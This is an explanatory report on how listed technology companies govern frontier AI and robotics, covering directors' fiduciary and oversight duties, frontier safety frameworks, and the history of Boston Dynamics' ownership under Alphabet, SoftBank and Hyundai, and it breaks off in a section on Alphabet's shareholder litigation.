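# Corporate governance of frontier AI and robotics at large listed technology companies

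## How a listed company is governed, and what a safety commitment adds

Corporate governance is the rules and habits that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can hold those people to account. Much of the most capable artificial intelligence comes from companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange, including Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, and some of them also build robots. Their directors owe long-established legal duties to shareholders, which courts enforce, though rarely. Most of these companies have also published a frontier safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. The frameworks date from 2023, and the companies mostly enforce them themselves.

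### Who decides what

Shareholders of an American listed company elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and supervises the managers, who run the business from day to day. Formally, the board holds nearly all the power. Under a Delaware statute, directors manage the company or direct those who do. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) started from that statute in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta in the state's business court.

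In practice boards make few decisions themselves. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, gave examples of the ones they must make: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the choice and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees make the rest, and Allen observed that ordinary decisions deep inside an organisation can still determine how the company fares. Managers would usually decide whether to release an AI model, while a large acquisition, such as the purchase of a robot maker, would more likely go to the board.

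Most of the law described below comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Microsoft, however, is incorporated in Washington State, and Tesla and SpaceX have reincorporated in Texas, which lets companies put tighter limits on shareholder lawsuits. SoftBank and Hyundai fall under Japanese and South Korean law, respectively.

### What directors owe shareholders

A fiduciary duty is a duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders care, which means informing themselves and deliberating before they act, and loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Courts enforce the duty of care leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court that finds no conflict of interest reviews how the directors reached a decision but not its merits. Allen stated that a judge may think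 a decision "stupid" or "egregious" and still have no ground to hold the directors liable, so long as they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. Allen argued that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess such decisions and that investors would lose in the long run if they did.

Suppose a board delays a model's release by six months because testers found that it helps beginners write malicious software. The company loses revenue, and a competitor may release a similar model first. A shareholder who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose, because the directors could cite the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators as business reasons to wait. The business judgment rule would equally protect a board that heard the same findings, discussed them honestly and released the model anyway.

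This conflicts with the common claim that directors must maximise profit quickly. The law professor Lynn Stout, in the Los Angeles Times' *'Maximizing shareholder value' is ill-conceived concept* (2012), called the supposed legal requirement "pure myth" and cited the business judgment rule. The courts agree, at least on timing. Law & Liberty's *The Future of Shareholder Wealth Maximization* quotes the Delaware case *Air Products v. Airgas*, which found no "per se duty to maximize shareholder value in the short term", though the essay adds that the long-run interest is still that of the shareholders.

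The long-run version of the claim has much better support. Miller (2023) argues that loyalty requires directors to aim sincerely at long-term value for shareholders, and forbids them to divert value to other groups when shareholders gain nothing from it over time. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site craigslist, challenged three measures by the site's controlling shareholders. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, one of these had cut eBay's stake from 28.4% to 24.9%. Chancellor Chandler reminded the directors that they had chosen a for-profit form. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) opens with the line "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Much of the disagreement between Stout and Miller seems to be about the difference between what directors must honestly intend and what a court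 will punish. A board that delays a product for safety reasons is at legal risk only if it declares that shareholders will never benefit, and few boards would record such a statement.

Pressure for speed therefore comes mostly from outside the law. Strine (2010), in *One Fundamental Corporate Governance Question We Face*, asked how companies can be run for the long term when most of their shareholders, including large institutions, hold the shares only briefly. Executives paid largely in stock have a further reason to watch the share price.

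A tighter limit applies to whose losses directors must consider. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued, arguing that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors who serve them should forgo profits that damage the wider economy. Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company. He said McRitchie had merely "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning effects on outsiders that a business does not pay for, such as pollution. Directors may look after employees, customers or the public if shareholders benefit too. But much of the harm people fear from AI is an externality. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses matter to the developer's board only so far as they affect the company through liability, regulation or reputation. Laster pointed out that founders can write a wider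 duty into a company's charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that includes such a duty.

### Selling, voting and suing

A shareholder who dislikes what a company builds can sell, but one sale has no effect on a company of Alphabet's size, and many of the largest holders are not free to sell. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, according to Laster, and the law requires many of them to diversify. An index fund has to hold whatever is in its index.

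Shareholders elect directors, usually every year, and a shareholder who meets certain ownership conditions can put a proposal on the ballot at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it. At Meta's 2022 meeting, the board opposed four proposals about harm to people outside the company or to the economy, including one on the risks of its virtual-reality "metaverse" and one on mental health.

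Dual-class shares weaken the vote further. Typically the public buys shares with one vote each while founders keep shares with ten. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and holds every such share casts 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. This is a majority once *f* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg's 13.6% of Meta, the figure in Laster's opinion, would give him about 61% by this formula. A company in which one person or group holds most of the votes is a controlled company, and the exchanges exempt it from some of their rules on independent directors. Proposals still go to a vote there, but their main use is to show what the other shareholders think.

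The debate over dual-class shares resumed in 2026, when SpaceX went public under a structure that gave Elon Musk nearly 85% control. The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long opposed such structures, told CNA that over time they entrench management and keep it from seeing the need for change. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reply that scattered shareholders are the real danger, because they leave a hired manager with no stake in the company and nobody to answer to. The evidence on returns is mixed. CNA cites a 2024 study in which American companies with several share classes outperformed the rest over five and ten years, and another paper in which their valuation premium turned into a discount about seven to nine years after listing. Neither study measured safety. A controlling founder can delay a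 product despite pressure from impatient investors, but can also release one over the objections of the rest of the board.

Shareholders can also go to court. The most important suit here is the derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers, with any damages going to the company. Because the right to sue belongs to the company, shareholders must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because most of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Many cases end at that step. Even plaintiffs who get past it will recover little for carelessness, because Delaware companies routinely adopt charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for breaches of care. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that these provisions do not cover disloyalty. Plaintiffs whose complaint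 is that directors were not paying attention therefore have to present it as a breach of loyalty.

### The oversight duty

Allen's 1996 opinion supplied the way to do that. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to refer patients, and the case cost it about $250 million. Its shareholders said the directors should have known. Allen thought their claims were extremely weak and called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a system exists to inform them about the company's legal compliance and performance. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so would make them liable. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this duty is part of the duty of loyalty.

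For years, directors' duty to monitor their company had little practical effect. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) gave it more force. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream. Its managers received ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2014, and according to the complaint the board heard about none of them. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to report on it. Three people died in the outbreak that followed. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Strine, by then Chief Justice, replied that this showed only what managers were doing. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, so the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor it. The court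 let the case proceed.

A plaintiff today can prove an oversight claim by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up any board-level system for reporting on the company's central risks, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored its reports. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough. Most suits fail because the company can produce a committee, a reporting schedule or an outside auditor, and the court will not examine whether these worked well.

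Boeing's shareholders have sued over the board's oversight of safety twice, with a settlement in the first case and a dismissal in the second. The first suit followed two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, and the settlement brought the company $237.5 million and a new Aerospace Safety Committee. The shareholders sued again after a panel blew out of a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet in January 2024 because workers had not put back its bolts. In the second case, Zurn (2026) recorded in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and that ninety-five pages of the complaint described reports the directors had received. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026, reasoning that treating thorough reporting as a string of ignored warnings would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty. Larkin, Bookout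 and Bannon (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board had even agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

Oversight claims face a high bar, but some proceed. Bonadurer reports in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* that in September 2025 the same court let most of a claim proceed against former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent. According to the complaint, they had no adequate system for overseeing compliance with drug regulation. Two months earlier, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers had gone to trial. It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so, according to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

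How this applies to AI is still informed guesswork, because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 14, 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. The law professor Pierluigi Matera, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the legal standard to stay the same but the evidence to change. In his view, directors should be able to show minutes with real discussion of AI risk, periodic reviews, and a way for bad news to reach them, but they need not understand a model's inner workings. Matera is mainly concerned with companies that use AI to monitor themselves, because the software may fail to flag a problem. He would then treat signs of faulty monitoring, such as a whistleblower's complaint that matches nothing in the system's output,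 as warnings themselves. The law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole enterprise, and that scattered oversight at lower levels is not enough.

Two features of the case law make an oversight suit over a dangerous model harder than these writers' advice might suggest. First, Blue Bell sold one product. A company that mainly sells AI models is fairly similar, but Alphabet and Amazon have many large businesses, and their lawyers could argue that no single model is mission critical. Second, Zurn distinguished business risk, where directors have wide discretion, from legal risk, where they have no discretion to break the law. A judge in an earlier case, whom Zurn cites, knew of no Delaware decision that imposed oversight liability for failing to monitor business risk alone. A court might well treat even a report that a new model could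 help someone build a weapon as a matter of business risk, unless releasing the model would break a law. New AI safety statutes could therefore strengthen shareholders' cases, even where the statutes give shareholders no rights.

### What a company must tell investors

Boeing's investors also sued in federal court over what the company had disclosed. That case was still pending in September 2026, after a setback on appeal in August, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. American securities law requires a listed company to describe its material risks in its annual report and to update them, and forbids it to mislead investors about anything material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Caremark's 1992 annual report is a typical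 example. The company disclosed the government investigations, said that penalties could seriously hurt the business, and gave no assurance that its reading of the law would prevail.

Importance is judged from the investor's point of view, so a company need not publish a model's safety results merely because the public wants to see them. But it takes a legal risk when it volunteers a claim that turns out to be false. Sneider (2026), in *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, counts 15 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2024, more than double the year before, and 12 more in the first half of 2025. The same rules apply to what a company tells investors about its own safety practices.

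### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve of them had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

The typical framework first lists ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, most commonly by helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks or automating AI research. For each, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards. Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical. A model reaches "high" for weapons if, for example, it gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known chemical, biological, radiological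 or nuclear threat. The company then tests its models, usually before release and sometimes during training. Seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out all of a model's abilities in testing, which is necessary because a test that misses some of them makes the model look safer than it is.

If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Deployment measures restrict what users can get from the model. Nine of the twelve companies state conditions under which they would halt a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk, state conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

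Somebody must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. All twelve companies describe some form of accountability, which may involve internal reviewers, the board or outside experts, but the people who make the final decision generally work for the company that wants to release the model. The wording can also leave the company a lot of discretion, as when xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

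A framework is a company policy, not a contract, which would require at least two parties to exchange promises. The company writes the framework alone and can change it, and all twelve companies provide for updates. A member of the public who relied on a framework would ordinarily have no right to enforce it. A framework can still matter in court. Investors can sue if a company misled them about its practices, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In an oversight suit, a framework would probably help the directors, at least if they had received regular reports under it, since Boeing's directors won on a similar record.

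General-purpose robots fit poorly into this scheme. They are meant for many tasks in places they share with people, such as warehouses or homes, and a large AI model usually controls them. The dangers that METR lists in the twelve frameworks do not include a machine injuring someone next to it, so that risk falls to product-safety law and whatever review the company's engineers carry out.

Companies differ in all of this, and four questions help to compare them. The first is who can stop a release or a project, which may be a review committee, the chief executive, the board or a founder with most of the votes. The second is what outsiders can see in securities filings, published frameworks and model cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. The third is what shareholders changed by selling, voting or suing, as opposed to what they asked for. The fourth is what happened to the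 safety commitments under financial or competitive pressure.

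## Boston Dynamics under Alphabet, SoftBank and Hyundai, 2013 to 2026

Boston Dynamics has had three listed owners since 2013, with different aims for largely the same robots. The company, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, makes the humanoid robot Atlas and the four-legged robot Spot. Google bought it in 2013, and Google's parent, Alphabet, later sold it to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, bought control in 2021 and the last outside shares in 2026.

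### Why Alphabet bought a robot maker and then sold it

Boston Dynamics was one of nine robotics companies that Google bought under Andy Rubin, a co-founder of the Android operating system. It had about 80 employees and millions of dollars in research contracts from the American military. Google did not disclose the price, but *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale* (Tobe, 2016) cites estimates from $60 million plus stock options to $500 million. Rubin left in October 2014. The robotics group, known as Replicant, then changed leaders several times, and its teams in Tokyo, San Francisco and Boston had trouble working together.

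The breakdown became public because Bloomberg News obtained minutes of a November 2015 meeting and some later emails, which had ended up on a forum that other Google employees could read. Jonathan Rosenberg, an adviser to Alphabet's chief executive, told the meeting that a startup could not spend 30% or more of its resources "on things that take 10 years". Demaitre (2016), in *Google, Boston Dynamics Part Ways*, took this remark as a sign of Alphabet's new priorities. According to Bloomberg, Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, answered that the work in Boston was the only way to get to a product and that his team was less fanciful than its colleagues supposed. In March 2016 Bloomberg reported that Alphabet wanted to sell Boston Dynamics, and named as possible buyers Toyota and Amazon, which already made robots for its own warehouses.

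The best-supported reason for the sale is financial. Two people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Alphabet did not expect a marketable product within a few years. The US Marine Corps had also turned down Boston Dynamics' LS3, a four-legged load carrier developed under a $10 million contract, because its engine was too loud. Alphabet was set up in 2015 to separate Google from its speculative projects, which probably made the cost of robotics harder to overlook. Alphabet's executives seem to have been right about the timing, since Boston Dynamics had sales of only $2 million in the year to March 2020.

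Poor integration helps to explain why Alphabet singled out Boston Dynamics. Aaron Edsinger, a director of robotics at Google in San Francisco, had tried to develop a cheap four-legged robot with Boston Dynamics and met "a bit of a brick wall". Lack of revenue does not explain the choice, because Alphabet moved its wider robotics effort into X, its research division, and those engineers also had little to sell. Alphabet might have kept a more cooperative unit for its research alone.

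Reputation was probably the least important reason for Alphabet's wish to sell Boston Dynamics. After a new Atlas video came out in February 2016 and spread online, a Google communications director warned colleagues of "negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". Vanian (2016) reports in *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company* that executives shared the worry. But the video appeared three months after Rosenberg's complaint about ten-year projects, so it can at most have strengthened an existing wish to sell.

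Almost all of this evidence comes from one leak, and none of it shows a shareholder demanding a sale. The pressure came from managers dividing up a budget. Under the business judgment rule, Alphabet's directors could have kept funding ten-year research with little fear of a lawsuit.

### SoftBank's short ownership

SoftBank agreed to buy the company in June 2017 and dates the acquisition to February 2018. *Sale of Shares in Subsidiary Boston Dynamics, Inc* (2020), which SoftBank published when it sold the company, reports sales of $1 million and a net loss of $63 million for the year to March 2019, then sales of $2 million and a loss of $103 million for the following year. Boston Dynamics' equity still rose by $83 million in the second year. New capital of roughly $186 million would explain the rise, presumably from SoftBank, the only shareholder.

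SoftBank briefly funded research that Alphabet had not wanted to fund. In December 2020 it agreed to sell control of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai at a valuation of $1.1 billion. It said that it regularly reviewed its companies to ensure it was "maximizing value for its shareholders as a global investment holding company", and that Hyundai could bring the robots to market faster.

Hyundai's side paid $880 million for 80% of Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics issued new shares amounting to 28% of the enlarged company, and SoftBank sold existing shares amounting to about 52%. At the agreed valuation, that works out to roughly $310 million for Boston Dynamics and $570 million for SoftBank. The deal closed on June 21, 2021, and SoftBank kept the remaining 20%.

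### What the last 9.65% was worth

SoftBank protected the shares it kept with a put option, which let it make someone else buy them on agreed terms if Boston Dynamics did not list on an American stock exchange. According to Digital Today's *Hyundai Motor Group to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics* (2026), Boston Dynamics had four years from the closing to list. SoftBank could exercise the option for 30 days from the fifth anniversary of the closing. By then its stake had shrunk to 9.65%, because Boston Dynamics had covered its losses by selling new shares, mostly to Hyundai's side.

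Boston Dynamics did not list, and SoftBank exercised its put option in early July 2026. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) confirmed this on July 16 but gave no price. In June, *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) had relayed the $325 million figure from a newspaper report. 헤럴드경제's *SoftBank put option window opens* gave a price nearer $300 million and described the terms as "predetermined". Digital Today also took the price to reflect the 2021 contract. The price therefore probably follows a rule the two sides agreed in 2021 rather than a new valuation, but the rule is not public.

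If $325 million bought 9.65% of the company, the whole was worth about $3.37 billion, or around 5.2 trillion won at the time. Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company, reported in a November regulatory filing that it had paid 46.5 billion won to raise its stake by 1.08 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). At that rate, the whole company would cost about 4.3 trillion won and SoftBank's stake about 415 billion. The reported price was therefore roughly right, though perhaps a little high in won.

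Other estimates were far higher. Hyundai Glovis had itself valued Boston Dynamics at 30 trillion won in an annual report, as *현대차그룹, 보스턴다이내믹스 지분 100% 품는다...정의선 회장 지분가치 10조 달할듯* (김) noted in June. Brokers' estimates in May ranged from 50 trillion to more than 100 trillion won, according to *Hyundai Motor Group Chairman Mulls Deepening Boston Dynamics IPO Dilemma* (Kim, 2026). Less than a year earlier, *Boston Dynamics* (Kim, 2025), an investor newsletter, had given a range of only 4 trillion to 10 trillion won.

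| Basis of the estimate | Whole company (trillion won) | 9.65% stake (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Glovis's payment, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3 | 0.42 |
| Reported option price, June 2026 | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Investor newsletter, August 2025 | 4 to 10 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Hyundai Glovis's own valuation | 30 | 2.9 |
| Brokers, May 2026 | 50 to 100 | 4.8 to 9.7 |

At the brokers' highest valuation, SoftBank's shares were worth about nineteen times what it received for them. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) reports that the market took the sale as a sign that no listing was near, since SoftBank would otherwise have kept its shares. But SoftBank may not have been able to keep them. If it had let its option lapse, the other shareholders would have had 30 days to require it to sell to them. If their price was similar, SoftBank could not have waited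 for a listing, and its decision to sell is weak evidence of the company's value. SoftBank also wanted cash for its investments in AI and data centres.

SoftBank was still investing in robotics. In October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering group, for about $5.4 billion. ABB had been planning to list the division as a separate company. The division already sells industrial robots in large numbers and had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024. At signing, the companies expected to complete the sale in mid-to-late 2026, subject to regulatory approval in jurisdictions including the European Union, China and the United States. SoftBank's reported proceeds from Boston Dynamics would cover about 6% of the price.

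A Hyundai Glovis filing of November 17 showed that Hyundai's companies and their chairman owned all of Boston Dynamics by the end of September 2026. Industry insiders told The Straits Times that decisions would now be faster, with little need to balance the demands of outside shareholders. SoftBank's exit also removed the only large shareholder with no other interest in the Hyundai group's affairs.

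### Thirty thousand robots a year

Hyundai's investors liked Atlas far more than Alphabet's managers had. After Hyundai showed a new version at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026, Hyundai Motor's shares rose from 308,500 won to 510,000 in about two weeks, a gain of roughly 65% (Chea, 2026, *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant*). By late May they were near 700,000. Investors were now paying for a humanoid robot that had yet to do regular factory work, which gave Hyundai's managers a strong reason to keep to an ambitious schedule.

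Hyundai plans to be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. The Korea Herald reports that 25,000 robots are to go to Hyundai and Kia plants before outside customers get any. Atlas is due to start work in 2028 at the group's new car plant in the US state of Georgia, where it will put parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai wants it to assemble components by 2030, if it proves reliable enough. *현대차 보스턴다이나믹스, 반도체 공장에 '아틀라스' 투입…내년 현장 테스트* (이, 2026) reports that GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer outside the group, is to test Atlas at a plant in 2027.

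In May 2026 the news site Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics was making four Atlas robots a month, far below the 2,500 a month implied by the 2028 target. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) cites estimates that each robot costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that the cost would fall to about $30,000 once the company had made 50,000. Several senior executives left around the beginning of the year, including the chief executive, Robert Playter. His successor, Rohit Prasad, took over on October 7. Prasad had led Amazon's work on AI and its Alexa assistant and has little background in robotics.

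Boston Dynamics now has real sales, but it loses much more money than it did under SoftBank. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue rose 29% to 136 billion won, and its net loss widened to 626.6 billion won, or more than $400 million. Yoo Ji-woong, an analyst at Daol Investment & Securities, told 헤럴드경제 that the company would use up the 1.3 trillion won from its last share issue by the end of the year and would need two or three more rounds before a listing. Rosenberg complained in 2015 about spending on work that would take ten years. Eleven years later the work is still unprofitable. The main change is that the company's owner has its own factories to put the robots in, and its share price depends partly on the robots.

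### The chairman's own shares

Chung Euisun, the group's executive chair, personally bought 20% of Boston Dynamics in 2021 for about 239 billion won, and he held 22.6% before SoftBank left. 경향신문's *정의선, 보스턴다이내믹스 지분에 1200억원 추가 투입…기업 공개에 탄력 붙을까* estimated in July 2026 that he would pay about 119 billion won more, raising his stake to about 25% if the shareholders split SoftBank's shares in proportion to their holdings. The listed companies Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis hold their stakes through a joint investment company, HMG Global, and Hyundai Glovis holds its stake directly.

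Chung's private interest can differ from that of the listed companies he runs, for example over the price of robots. Suppose Hyundai Motor pays Boston Dynamics 10 million won more for an Atlas than it is worth. Hyundai Motor's indirect stake of about 31% recovers only about 3.1 million won of that, while Chung's personal stake gains about 2.5 million won. (This ignores tax and any shares he owns in the carmakers.) Industry estimates put the price of an Atlas at around 200 million won, so 25,000 of them would bring in 5 trillion won, many times Boston Dynamics' current revenue. The group's own plants would be the main customers, and the price they agreed to pay would largely determine Boston Dynamics' value in a listing.

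Chung has an unusually strong personal reason to want Boston Dynamics to be valued highly. The group's main companies own one another in a circle. Hyundai Mobis is the largest shareholder of Hyundai Motor, which owns part of Kia, which owns part of Hyundai Mobis. Chung holds only about 0.3% of Hyundai Mobis, so his control depends on this circle and on his father's shares. Kim (2026) reports industry estimates that he would need 7 trillion to 8 trillion won to take over his father's position and undo the circle. Selling Boston Dynamics shares after a listing is the obvious way to raise the money. An analyst at Samsung Securities calculated that Boston Dynamics would have to be worth at least 50 trillion won for the plan to work.

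Solidarity for Economic Reform, a South Korean shareholder-rights group, objects to Chung buying any shares in Boston Dynamics. It argues that Hyundai group companies should own the stake themselves because they expect to benefit from working with Boston Dynamics, and that Chung should explain publicly why he needs to exercise any right to buy. Critics say his purchases may breach a rule in South Korea's Commercial Act against directors taking business opportunities that belong to their company. A Hyundai official told the Kyunghyang Shinmun newspaper that Chung had invested his own money to show that he took responsibility for a new business, and that his stake had grown because he kept contributing while Boston Dynamics made losses.

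The reply is somewhat convincing for 2021, when Chung took a real risk on a company with almost no sales, but less so for 2026. The extra 2.4 percentage points he stood to gain would cost about 119 billion won at the option price but were worth about 720 billion won on Hyundai Glovis's own valuation. If that valuation was roughly right, the option let its holders buy shares far below their value, and every share Chung took was one the listed companies' shareholders did not get. If the true value of the company was closer to 5 trillion won, he gained little.

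It is unclear how far independent directors examined the purchase. 헤럴드경제 reported in June that the companies investing through HMG Global did not need a board vote on it and would probably just inform their boards, while other reports that month said a board had approved it at a meeting on June 22. According to *Companies Are Making Their Own Decisions Following SoftBank's BD Put Option* (Lee, 2026), Hyundai Motor said on its July earnings call that each company was making its own decision. At the end of 2022, Chung was both a chief executive of Hyundai Motor and chair of its board, and six of its eleven directors were outside directors.

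Listing Boston Dynamics would raise the conflict again. Investors have bid up Hyundai Motor's shares partly because of Atlas, and some of that value could move to the newly listed company. South Korea's Financial Services Commission has said it will in principle forbid subsidiaries of listed companies from listing, with exceptions. In May the government was also considering whether to make parent companies' boards owe a duty to shareholders in such cases, even when the subsidiary lists abroad. Hyundai says it has not decided anything, but people in the industry have mentioned listing dates from 2027 to 2030.

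### The union's objection

The most open resistance to Atlas has come from workers. On January 22, 2026, Hyundai Motor's union declared that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without an agreement between labour and management (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*). Its argument was about cost. Three workers covering a position around the clock earn a combined 300 million won or so a year. The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall* compared this with an estimated 200 million won for an Atlas and 14 million a year to maintain it. A robot that replaced all three workers would pay for itself in about eight months.

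Chang Tai-woo, a professor of industrial engineering at Kyonggi University, told The Korea Herald that Atlas might master one or two tasks in the near term but that replacing skilled workers on a large scale would probably take decades. Chang also recalled that in 2014 the union fiercely opposed "smart factory" technology, which Hyundai now uses throughout its operations.

In June, 92% of workers voted to authorise a strike, and they demanded a veto over the robots, according to Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*. Workers went on strike in July. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, Hyundai denied that the strike was about Atlas, saying that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions and that the first robots would go only to the American plant. The company settled with the strikers in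 August, according to *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026).

The union's effect on Hyundai's plans is hard to determine. Hyundai had chosen Georgia before the January declaration, and the plant there is closer to Boston Dynamics. But Hyundai's managers knew their union well, and the American plant has no comparable opposition. The prospect of a dispute may have affected where Atlas starts work, though it has not changed the 2028 date.

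### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their own general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses where possible. The signatories did not rule out military customers, and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence.

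The promise was notable because Boston Dynamics had relied largely on military research money before Google bought it. As with a frontier safety framework, outsiders ordinarily have no way to enforce it. Hyundai already owned most of Boston Dynamics in 2022 but did not sign. One of its companies, Hyundai Rotem, makes military equipment, so the group could one day have a commercial reason to want an armed robot.

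The pledge appears to still hold after the move to mass production, though it has hardly been tested. Hyundai's published plans for Atlas are all industrial, and its July 2026 statement on robotics strategy neither repeated nor withdrew the pledge. The pledge is easy to keep while most of the robots are meant for Hyundai's own factories, but it could become harder to keep once Hyundai has spare capacity and a defence ministry wants to buy.

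### Google's return as a partner

At the same trade fair in January 2026, Hyundai announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, which develops models for controlling robots. 아시아투데이's *[마켓파워] 나스닥 바라보는 보스턴다이내믹스…‘소뱅 지분’ 최대변수로* describes the strategy as combining Hyundai's factories with AI from large technology companies. Alphabet had sold Boston Dynamics when building the robots was mainly a mechanical problem and the company had no clear product. Alphabet can now supply the software and learn from the machines while Hyundai covers the losses.

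The partnership also divides responsibility for safety. Google can test how its model behaves before handing it over, but Hyundai decides how fast an Atlas may move, what it may lift and how close to people it may work. A fault could come from either company's part or from the combination. Analysts have also named Google as a possible investor in Boston Dynamics before a listing. If Google bought new shares, Alphabet would again own part of the company it sold, and Chung's stake would shrink unless he bought more.

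## Alphabet's shareholders: a settled lawsuit and the 2026 votes on AI

Shareholders had no visible part in Alphabet's decision to sell Boston Dynamics. On other matters, they have since sued the company's directors and tried to outvote them. Two public pension funds sued in 2021 over Google's antitrust violations. In 2025 they obtained a new board committee, a reorganised compliance staff and a spending commitment that a federal court can enforce. In June 2026 other shareholders put five proposals related to AI to a vote. All five failed, and the most popular won about 12% of the votes cast. The lawsuit achieved more than the proposals, but it was about competition law, and the new committee's charter does not mention AI.

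### What the pension funds obtained

The retirement funds of Detroit's police and firefighters and of public employees in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, brought a derivative suit alleging that Alphabet's directors had failed for more than a decade to monitor Google's exposure to antitrust law in search, advertising and the Play app store. Most of the evidence came from lawsuits brought by others. *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by the funds' law firm, Scott+Scott, lists more than 1.1 million pages that Google had given the Texas attorney general and over 52,000 pages of trial exhibits. By mid-2025 Google had lost three antitrust cases. This gave the funds a stronger position than most plaintiffs with an oversight claim, because they could point to broken laws and not just to business risk.

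The two sides reached an outline agreement in April 2025, and the case never went to trial. Kohler notes in *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight. Should You as Well?* that Alphabet promised changes instead of restitution.

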